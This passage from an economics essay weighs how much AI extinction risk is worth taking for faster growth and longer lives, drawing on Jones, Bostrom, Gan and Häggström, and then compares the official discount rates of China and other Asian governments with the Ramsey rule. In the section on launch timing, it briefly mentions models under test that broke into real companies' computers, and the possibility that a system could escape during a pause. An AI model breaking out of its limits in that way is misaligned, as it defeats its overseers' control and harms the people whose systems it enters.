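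These payments depend less on the value of life. Using Jones's figure for that value lowers the payment from 87.5 percent of consumption to about 80 percent. The payments are so high because the people making them are about to become very rich. At 30 percent growth, someone who gives up 87.5 percent of their consumption returns to today's standard of living in seven years. Such payments are a good bargain for people in a boom, but they are a poor guide to how much a government could raise before one starts.

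### What longer lives are worth

The acceptable risk is much higher if AI also helps people live longer. Jones supposes that the technology behind 10 percent growth would also cure diseases and halve the death rate, doubling life expectancy to 200 years. The acceptable risk then rises from 4.9 to 29 percent with η = 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 percent with η = 3.

Almost all of this willingness to accept risk comes from the longer lives. If AI halved the death rate but left growth at 2 percent, people with η = 2 should still accept a 26 percent risk of extinction. Extra income makes each year of life slightly better, and that benefit has a ceiling, while medicine adds years of life, which extinction would take away. Someone who might die of cancer or in an AI disaster cares about the total risk of dying, so a large enough fall in one risk can make up for a rise in the other.

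A person who gives little weight to the incomes of rich descendants because η is 2 or more can't use those incomes to justify a dangerous boom, but can consistently take a large risk for a cure that lengthens lives. At η = 1, the income alone would justify a risk of 36 percent.

Growiec and Prettner barely consider life extension. They discuss medicine mainly as protection against human extinction from other causes, such as pandemics, and note that this risk is tiny compared with the risk from AI. Humanity could indeed expect to last for hundreds of thousands of years if it faced only natural risks. But an individual's chance of dying this year is around 1 percent, so a cure for ageing could reduce a living person's risk of death by far more than it reduces humanity's risk of extinction.

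Bostrom's simplest model counts only years of life for people who already exist. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, doctors could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence now would kill everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy as long as

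(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97 percent. Growth doesn't appear in this inequality at all. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease.

The 97 percent limit on acceptable risk depends on medicine stopping ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent. The figure also depends on valuing a year in the distant future as much as next year. At a pure time preference of 3 percent, 1,400 expected years count for about as much as 33 years today, and the 40 years count for 18. The limit then drops to 44 percent, closer to Jones's 29 percent.

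People may also value additional years less when they already have many. Few would bet their lives on a coin toss that could double the time they have left. Bostrom uses a moderate estimate of this effect from health economics, a curvature of 0.26, which implies that someone would take the bet only if the chance of winning were at least 60 percent. With average lifespans, this estimate lowers the 97 percent limit to 93 percent and the discounted limit from 44 percent to about 35 percent.

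This curvature is far milder than an η of 2 for income, which is why the gains from longevity remain so large. But researchers estimated it from choices within normal lifespans, and nobody knows from experience whether the nine-hundredth year would be worth nearly as much as the fiftieth.

### Launching now, later or never

The limits so far assume a choice between launching AI immediately and never launching it. A government or developer can also wait for a safer system, and having that option makes even much smaller risks unacceptable.

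In Bostrom's next model, safety work reduces the danger by a steady proportion each year while people continue to die at the ordinary rate. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before AI and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let k be the yearly rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The best policy is to wait until the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + δ + k)

and then launch. The top of the fraction is the fall in the death rate that people miss while they wait. A larger k lowers the acceptable risk, because waiting then achieves more.

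| Fall in risk per year of waiting | Acceptable risk at launch, δ = 0 | Best wait if the risk is now 50% | Acceptable risk at launch, δ = 3% | Best wait if the risk is now 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | 37% | 29 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 15% | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 3.2% | 3.9 years |

If each year of waiting removes a tenth of the danger, the highest acceptable risk at launch falls from 97 percent to 19 percent. Jones's 29 percent also falls. With η = 2, a halved death rate and the same rate of safety progress, people should launch AI only once the risk is down to about 5 percent. Jones accepts that it may be best to delay AI while the risk can still be lowered, and applies the original calculation to the risk that remains.

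Without discounting, very slow and very fast safety progress both favour short waits, because slow progress reduces the risk too little to justify a long wait and fast progress soon removes most of it. Discounting lengthens most waits because the centuries after a launch count for less.

Better lives after the launch shorten the best wait. If a year after a successful launch is worth twice as much as a year now, the best wait at 10 percent progress and 3 percent discounting falls from 11.3 to 6.7 years. Further improvements shorten it by less and less. At those rates, launching while the risk was above 34 percent would not make sense, however good life afterward became.

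These calculations assume that researchers progress at the same rate at every stage. Bostrom thinks they will learn fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists but before anyone deploys it widely, because they can then study the system itself and use it in their research. This period might last from weeks to about a year, followed by slower gains. In many of his scenarios, developers should therefore move quickly until they have such a system and then pause for months or a few years, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

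This conflicts with Gan's finding that a pause works best at the start of rapid progress. Gan treats a system as dangerous while its developer is still studying it, whereas Bostrom assumes that the danger comes with deployment and that a finished system can be safely held back. Bostrom's assumption is harder to rely on after recent incidents in which models under test broke into real companies' computers. If a system could escape or a rival could steal it during the pause, more of the waiting should come before anyone builds it.

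In Bostrom's model, a developer does better by using test results to decide when to launch an AI system than by choosing the date in advance. The developer does not know whether the initial risk is 1 percent, 99 percent or something in between. Each time safety work cuts the risk by a fifth, the developer runs a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk. The developer launches early if the system keeps passing and waits longer if it keeps failing. However, a system with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone would still pass four tests out of five.

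### Whose lives and whose consent

The best time to launch depends on how long a person has left to live. Suppose each year of waiting cuts the risk by a tenth and nobody discounts later years. Someone with 10 years left should want to launch once the risk is down to 48 percent, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it is down to 13 percent. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor generally gain most from an early launch, so a society that gives extra weight to the worst off should launch sooner than one that weighs everyone equally.

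Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that nobody has asked people alive today. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks a developer should have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before launching superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. The surgery comparison is weakest on this point, because a surgeon operates on a patient who has agreed, whereas one developer's launch would put everybody at risk.

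Bostrom notes that the probability of doom can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. Under the simplest model, killing 97 percent of people for certain would then be justified if it let the remaining 3 percent live 1,400 years, because the average lifespan would rise from 40 to 42 years. Hardly anyone would accept that policy. Giving extra weight to the worst off, as Bostrom suggests for the timing of a launch, would count strongly against it.

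Häggström also objects to leaving out future generations, and to measuring people's interests by their well-being instead of by what they want. Many people want their grandchildren to have children, or want humanity to continue after they die. Bostrom considers affection between living people, but argues that it roughly cancels out, because young people who want their grandparents to live have a reason to hurry, just as grandparents have a reason to wait. Nothing similar offsets concern for people who don't exist yet.

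Even slight concern for later generations can justify a much longer wait before launching advanced AI. Suppose the risk from launching is now 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. People who care only about their own lifespans should launch after eight months, at a risk of 19 percent. If they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations, they could wait almost eleven years and launch at a risk of 6 percent.

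Longer lives change the answer in Jones's model, which also counts people who are not yet born. If η is 2, unlimited wealth alone would justify a risk of only 3.1 percent, because less discounting gives more weight to the future that could be lost. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and that larger future population mostly determines the result. A planner who expects birth rates to fall as people live longer should not rely on the 91 percent figure.

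Lashkari's question of whether extinction is simply the death of every individual also matters to this choice. Growiec and Prettner suggest that people may accept a higher risk for themselves than they would for humanity. Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of people, but acknowledges that many would find the risk to everyone much worse.

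Bostrom has replied to such criticisms in an online discussion of the paper. He regards the interests of existing people as one part of a plausible moral view, not the whole of it, and thinks it useful to work out what each part implies. His earlier work did this for the interests of future generations. He also argues that governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. Critics answered that caring somewhat less about future people is very different from being indifferent to whether any exist.

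Häggström suspects that readers will use the paper to defend a race to superintelligence despite its limited scope. Bostrom warns in the paper that it does not support any particular policy, but much of his caution is about pauses. He writes that a pause could backfire, for example by pushing development into military programmes or less cooperative countries, by letting faster chips accumulate that later make progress more abrupt, or by becoming a permanent ban. A leading developer that pauses to use its lead for safety work avoids many of these dangers, because its pause ends when a rival catches up.

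### Would the cures come anyway?

The case for accepting a large risk depends on the prospect of longer lives, so it is weaker if people could get them without superintelligence. Medical research might slow ageing on its own, or with specialised AI systems that can design drugs but cannot take over.

Only the gains that people could not get another way count in favour of the dangerous technology. In Jones's model with η = 2, the acceptable risk falls from 29 percent to 4.3 percent if medicine would halve the death rate whether or not people took the gamble. That is slightly lower than when AI brought only income. If safer research would deliver half of the improvement, the acceptable risk is still 18 percent.

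Bostrom agrees that better medicine would be a reason to wait longer. If people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch superintelligence, when it could be much safer and most people alive now would still be alive to benefit. People would have this reason to wait as soon as they could foresee the medical breakthrough. But he considers such a breakthrough more likely if superintelligence is decades away. He also thinks AI short of superintelligence is unlikely to lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and must then reach billions of patients.

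Some of those delays would apply to superintelligence too. It might design a treatment in a day, but if doctors still had to follow patients for years to learn whether the treatment was safe, people would not gain the 1,400-year life expectancy as soon as superintelligence launched. Each year of unavoidable trials shortens superintelligence's lead over slower research.

Slower research could also lower the acceptable risk even if the cure took decades. Suppose slower research would bring the same 1,400-year life expectancy in twenty years, without any risk of extinction. In Bostrom's simplest model, about 61 percent of people alive today would live to benefit. The largest extinction risk worth taking to get the cure now would then drop from 97 percent to 38 percent. It would be 27 percent for someone expected to live another 60 years. Someone expected to live another 10 years would have only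 a one in seven chance of living to see the later cure, and should still accept a risk of up to 86 percent.

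## Discount rates chosen by governments of fast-growing economies

Chinese planners have already had to decide how much to spend on people who would soon be several times richer. GDP per person in China grew by about 10 percent a year in the early 2000s. At that pace, the Ramsey rule gives a discount rate of 20 percent if η is 2 and there is no impatience. In 2006 the government told its officials to use 8 percent. At that rate, a benefit of $1 million in twenty years is worth about $202,000 today, eleven times as much as at 20 percent.

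### The official rates

China's 8 percent discount rate comes from a national manual for appraising construction projects, *Inform on Economic Assessment Method and Parameter of Construction Projects*, from the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's planning agency. The manual's editorial board included bankers, engineers and academics as well as commission officials. According to *Theory and Practice in the Choice of Social Discount Rate*, a survey for the Asian Development Bank by Zhuang, Liang and colleagues (2007), the rate is a weighted average of society's rate of time preference, estimated at around 4.5 to 6 percent, and the return on capital, estimated at around 9 to 11 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, the average is 8 percent if about 58 percent of the money for public projects would otherwise have gone into investment.

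The manual recommends a lower rate for long-lived projects. The Chinese transport ministry's 2009 rules for ports and waterways, *水运建设项目经济评价方法与参数*, let analysts use a rate below 8 percent in special cases if they give reasons, but never below 6 percent.

According to Zhuang and colleagues, India and Pakistan used a discount rate of 12 percent in the mid-2000s and the Philippines used 15 percent, all based on the opportunity cost of capital. The Philippine planning agency cut its rate to 10 percent in 2016. In South Korea, the Korea Development Institute, which screens large public projects for the government, lowered its rate in steps from 7.5 percent in the early 2000s to 4.5 percent in 2017.

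The table compares these rates with those the Ramsey rule gives when δ is zero. The growth figures are rounded averages of World Bank data, except the last one for China, which comes from the National Bureau of Statistics' *中华人民共和国2025年国民经济和社会发展统计公报* (2026).

| Country and date of rate | Growth of GDP per person | Ramsey rate, η = 1.5 | Ramsey rate, η = 2 | Official rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1993 | 11% (1991–95) | 16.5% | 22% | 12% |
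| China, 2006 | 10% (2002–06) | 15% | 20% | 8% |
| China, still in use | 5.1% (2025) | 7.7% | 10.2% | 8% |
| India, mid-2000s | 5% (2002–06) | 7.5% | 10% | 12% |
| Pakistan, mid-2000s | 3% (2002–06) | 4.5% | 6% | 12% |
| Philippines, mid-2000s | 3% (2002–06) | 4.5% | 6% | 15% |
| Philippines, 2016 | 5% (2012–16) | 7.5% | 10% | 10% |
| South Korea, 2017 | 2.5% (2013–17) | 3.8% | 5% | 4.5% |

China's official rates were well below what the Ramsey rule implies in both periods of rapid growth. In the other three countries surveyed in the mid-2000s, official rates were above it. The fastest-growing of the four countries used the lowest rate and one of the slowest used the highest, which is the reverse of the ranking the rule implies.

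Discount rates also did not reliably fall as growth slowed. China's growth dropped to 7.8 percent in 1998 (Lin 1999, *我国通货紧缩的成因与对策*), but the government kept the 12 percent rate. It cut the rate to 8 percent eight years later, when growth was speeding up. The Philippines also cut its rate after growth had risen. Only South Korea's rate fell along with its growth.

China has kept its social discount rate at 8 percent for twenty years while growth has halved. Wang, Li and colleagues (2007), who worked on the 2006 manual, wrote in *Explanation on the 3rd Edition of "Construction Projects Economic Evaluation Method"* that officials must measure and adjust its parameters periodically. But the transport ministry's *公路建设项目可行性研究报告编制办法* (2026), draft rules for highway studies published in July, refers analysts to existing regulations for the social discount rate. Slower growth has brought the rate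 implied by the Ramsey rule close to the official one.

### Where the numbers came from

Most of these governments were trying to measure what else the money could earn, so their rates unsurprisingly did not follow growth. *建设项目经济评价参数研究*, a study of appraisal methods by the Chinese construction ministry's standards institute, says many Chinese economists take this view and treat the opportunity cost of capital as a constant that analysts can estimate from past data. The study also mentions a proposal to use the past growth rate of national income as the discount rate, which would have given China about 10 percent, the same as the Ramsey rule with η = 1 and no impatience.

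*基于社会折现率视角的消费与投资利率变动分析* estimates the two components of China's social discount rate and finds that the time preference rate tended to rise while the return on capital fell. But their weighted averages for China's regions stayed between 6 and 8 percent, so even a government that updated its estimates every year might have found little reason to change the official rate.

Scarce capital helps explain the high rates elsewhere. Zhuang and colleagues point out that developing countries often have little capital, weak banks and limited access to foreign lenders, so public money has more valuable alternative uses. A high rate is also a simple way to reject some projects when a government has more good ones than it can afford. China differed because its people and firms saved so much, which tends to lower the return on capital and any discount rate that officials derive from it.

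Convention seems to have influenced governments' choices too. When Zhuang and colleagues wrote, the Asian Development Bank applied a minimum return of 10 to 12 percent to "all countries and all projects all the time", although it said in its guidelines that returns differ considerably between countries. India and Pakistan both used 12 percent despite their different growth rates. Health economists conventionally use a lower rate. The Center for Global Development reports that 85 percent of the longer-term studies in a global registry discount both costs and health benefits at 3 percent. *On discount rates for economic evaluations in global health* argues that growth justifies at least 5 percent in low- and lower-middle-income countries.

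World Bank staff had long used discount rates of 10 to 12 percent, but a 2016 guidance note tied the rate to growth through the Ramsey rule. It suggested 6 percent for a developing country expected to grow at about 3 percent per person, and a higher rate where growth would be faster. If η is 2 and δ is zero, the same rule gives 20 percent for China in the early 2000s. But the note's immediate effect was to lower the default rate for the many borrowers with modest growth prospects.

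Chinese officials may also have accepted the Ramsey rule but thought that extra income loses value slowly as people get richer. With no impatience and 10 percent growth, the rule gives a rate of 8 percent if η is 0.8. A recent study, *Determining a Discount Rate for Pharmacoeconomic Evaluations in China*, supports a value that low. It estimates η at 0.75, pure time preference at 2 percent and future consumption growth at 3.45 percent a year. After a small deduction for uncertainty about growth, it recommends a rate of 4.46 percent for assessing medicines, instead of the 5 percent in Chinese guidelines. With the same inputs but η = 2, the rate would be about 8.3 percent.

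There is little sign that officials reasoned this way when they set the 8 percent rate. With η at 0.8 and no impatience, India's rate in the mid-2000s would have been 4 percent, a third of the rate it used. These rates mostly measure the return on capital, so they are poor evidence of how much any of these societies cared about inequality between generations.

### How long officials expected the boom to last

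The 15 and 20 percent figures in the table are based on 10 percent growth continuing for as long as the project lasts. An official in 2006 had good reason to doubt that it would, because growth in Japan and South Korea had slowed as they caught up with richer countries.

China's growth did slow, and by 2025 GDP per person was about three and a half times its 2006 level. In 2006, an official with perfect foresight would have valued a dollar in 2025 at about 8 cents with an η of 2, or 15 cents with an η of 1.5. Discounting at the official rate of 8 percent gives 22 cents, and discounting at 20 percent gives about 2 cents. The official rate was still too low by the formula's standard, but the error was far smaller than a comparison with 20 percent suggests.

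Consumption per person also grew roughly 2 percentage points a year more slowly than GDP per person during the boom, because national saving rose from about 37 percent of GDP in 2000 to about half in 2010. At 8 percent consumption growth, the Ramsey rate is 12 to 16 percent rather than 15 to 20.

Some Chinese economists have proposed a discount rate that is lower for years further in the future. Li (2025), in *社会折现率及相关指标的实证研究*, describes a schedule that starts at 6 to 8 percent for the first ten years, drops to 4 percent for years 18 to 28 and reaches 2 percent after fifty years. Its justification is uncertainty about future rates. The expected end of a boom would be another reason for a falling rate, since incomes would then grow more slowly.

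Richer people travel more and send more goods, so a road's benefits grow with the economy, but this does not justify a discount rate as low as 8 percent. The transport ministry's draft rules already require analysts to forecast future GDP and population and to derive traffic from them. The estimated benefits therefore already include the effect of growth, and lowering the discount rate for the same reason would count it twice.

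### Why people saved so much

China's saving is harder to reconcile with the case against sacrifice than its discount rate is. People who expect to be much richer should save less now, yet by 2010 China was saving about half of its income. That was closer than almost any other large economy came to the two-thirds that Arrow considered an unacceptable strain. Saving also rose during booms in South Korea, where it passed a third of GDP in the 1980s, and in India, where it went from about a quarter to more than a third between 2000 and 2007.

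High returns may justify some of this saving. Suppose capital income was half of China's output, investment was 40 percent of output, output grew at 10 percent a year and depreciation was 4 percent. Harberger and Jenkins's formula then gives a return of 13.5 percent. If consumption grows at 8 percent, that return is above the Ramsey rate when η is 1.5 but below it when η is 2. Whether China saved too much therefore depends on η, whose value nobody knows precisely.

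But most households earned far less than 13.5 percent on their savings. They kept much of their money in bank deposits, whose interest rates the government capped, and in several years inflation was higher than the interest. A 13.5 percent return therefore doesn't explain why they saved.

Fear of illness and poverty in old age is a plausible explanation for the saving. In the early 2000s most rural residents had no health insurance, and many urban workers had lost the housing and medical care that state-owned firms used to provide. Suppose a household has a 90 percent chance of doubling its consumption in seven years and a 10 percent chance of an illness that cuts its consumption to a quarter of today's level. With η = 2, a dollar saved until then is worth 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.1 × 16, or about $1.83 today, so the household should save even if its bank pays no interest. If insurance covered the illness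 and consumption were certain to double, the same dollar would be worth only 25 cents.

A household with a high η can therefore save a great deal. It saves because it fears becoming poor, when extra money would matter much more to it. This is consistent with the case against sacrificing for richer descendants, since the household is protecting itself against a future in which it is not rich.

Limited credit is a weaker explanation by itself. Families that cannot borrow much have to save in advance for a home or a child's education, and they cannot spend their future wages now. This explains why they do not run up debts in a boom, but they could still spend everything they earn. Limited credit matters more when home prices are rising, because the deposit a young couple needs keeps growing.

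Growth can also raise national saving without anyone becoming thriftier. Suppose every worker saves a fifth of their income at 40 and spends the money at 65, and ignore interest. In an economy without growth, the old spend as much as the young save. After 25 years of 10 percent growth, today's 40-year-olds earn about 12 times as much as today's 65-year-olds did at that age, so the old spend only a twelfth of what the young save. The country saves a lot, even though each person spends their whole income over their lifetime and leaves nothing to descendants.

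Chinese companies also saved, keeping large profits to reinvest, and until 2007 state-owned firms paid the central government no dividends. Household income is still a small part of the economy. 中国信息报 (2026), the statistics bureau's newspaper, puts average disposable income in 2025 at 43,377 yuan, which is 44 percent of GDP per person. Much of the rest goes to firms and the government, though household surveys may also miss some income. So a high national saving rate is poor evidence of what ordinary people wanted to leave to the future.

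Some of the saving was certainly for children, as when parents bought a flat for a son before he married. They gave up consumption for someone likely to be richer than they were. But they were helping a particular person when he had little money, which is easier to justify than a transfer to the average citizen of 2050.

### From catch-up growth to an AI boom

China's boom depended on investment in factories, power stations and railways, whereas the advice to save less takes growth as given. If households and firms had consumed that money because they expected to become rich, the country would have grown more slowly. An AI boom would likewise need chips, data centres and power plants before most people saw higher incomes. Unlike a world that is inventing new technology, China could import machinery and methods that richer countries had already developed.

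China's growth was also easier to predict than AI-driven growth, because officials could look at richer neighbours to see roughly how far incomes might rise and when growth might slow. Governments facing advanced AI do not know whether growth will reach 3 percent or 30, and averaging present values across those possibilities supports a lower discount rate than the fast forecast alone would. These governments would therefore have better grounds than China had for using a rate well below η times 10 percent.

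We can't use any of these official rates to decide how much to spend on preventing extinction. They were meant for projects such as ports and highways, in economies that would continue to exist with or without those projects. Under the Chinese waterway rules, analysts usually evaluate a project over 20 to 30 years and ignore anything later. That omits little when the benefit is cheaper shipping, because at 8 percent a dollar 30 years away is worth only about 10 cents today. But most of the benefit of preventing extinction would come after those 20 to 30 years.

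For ordinary projects, the record suggests that governments would be slow to adjust their discount rates during a boom. China kept its 1993 rate for 13 years and has not changed the rate since replacing it in 2006. In 13 years, people become 3.7 times richer at 10 percent growth and 49 times richer at 30 percent. An agency that kept using an 8 percent discount rate throughout a 30 percent boom would value a million dollars received in twenty years at $202,000. Under the Ramsey rule with η = 2, the value would be $6.
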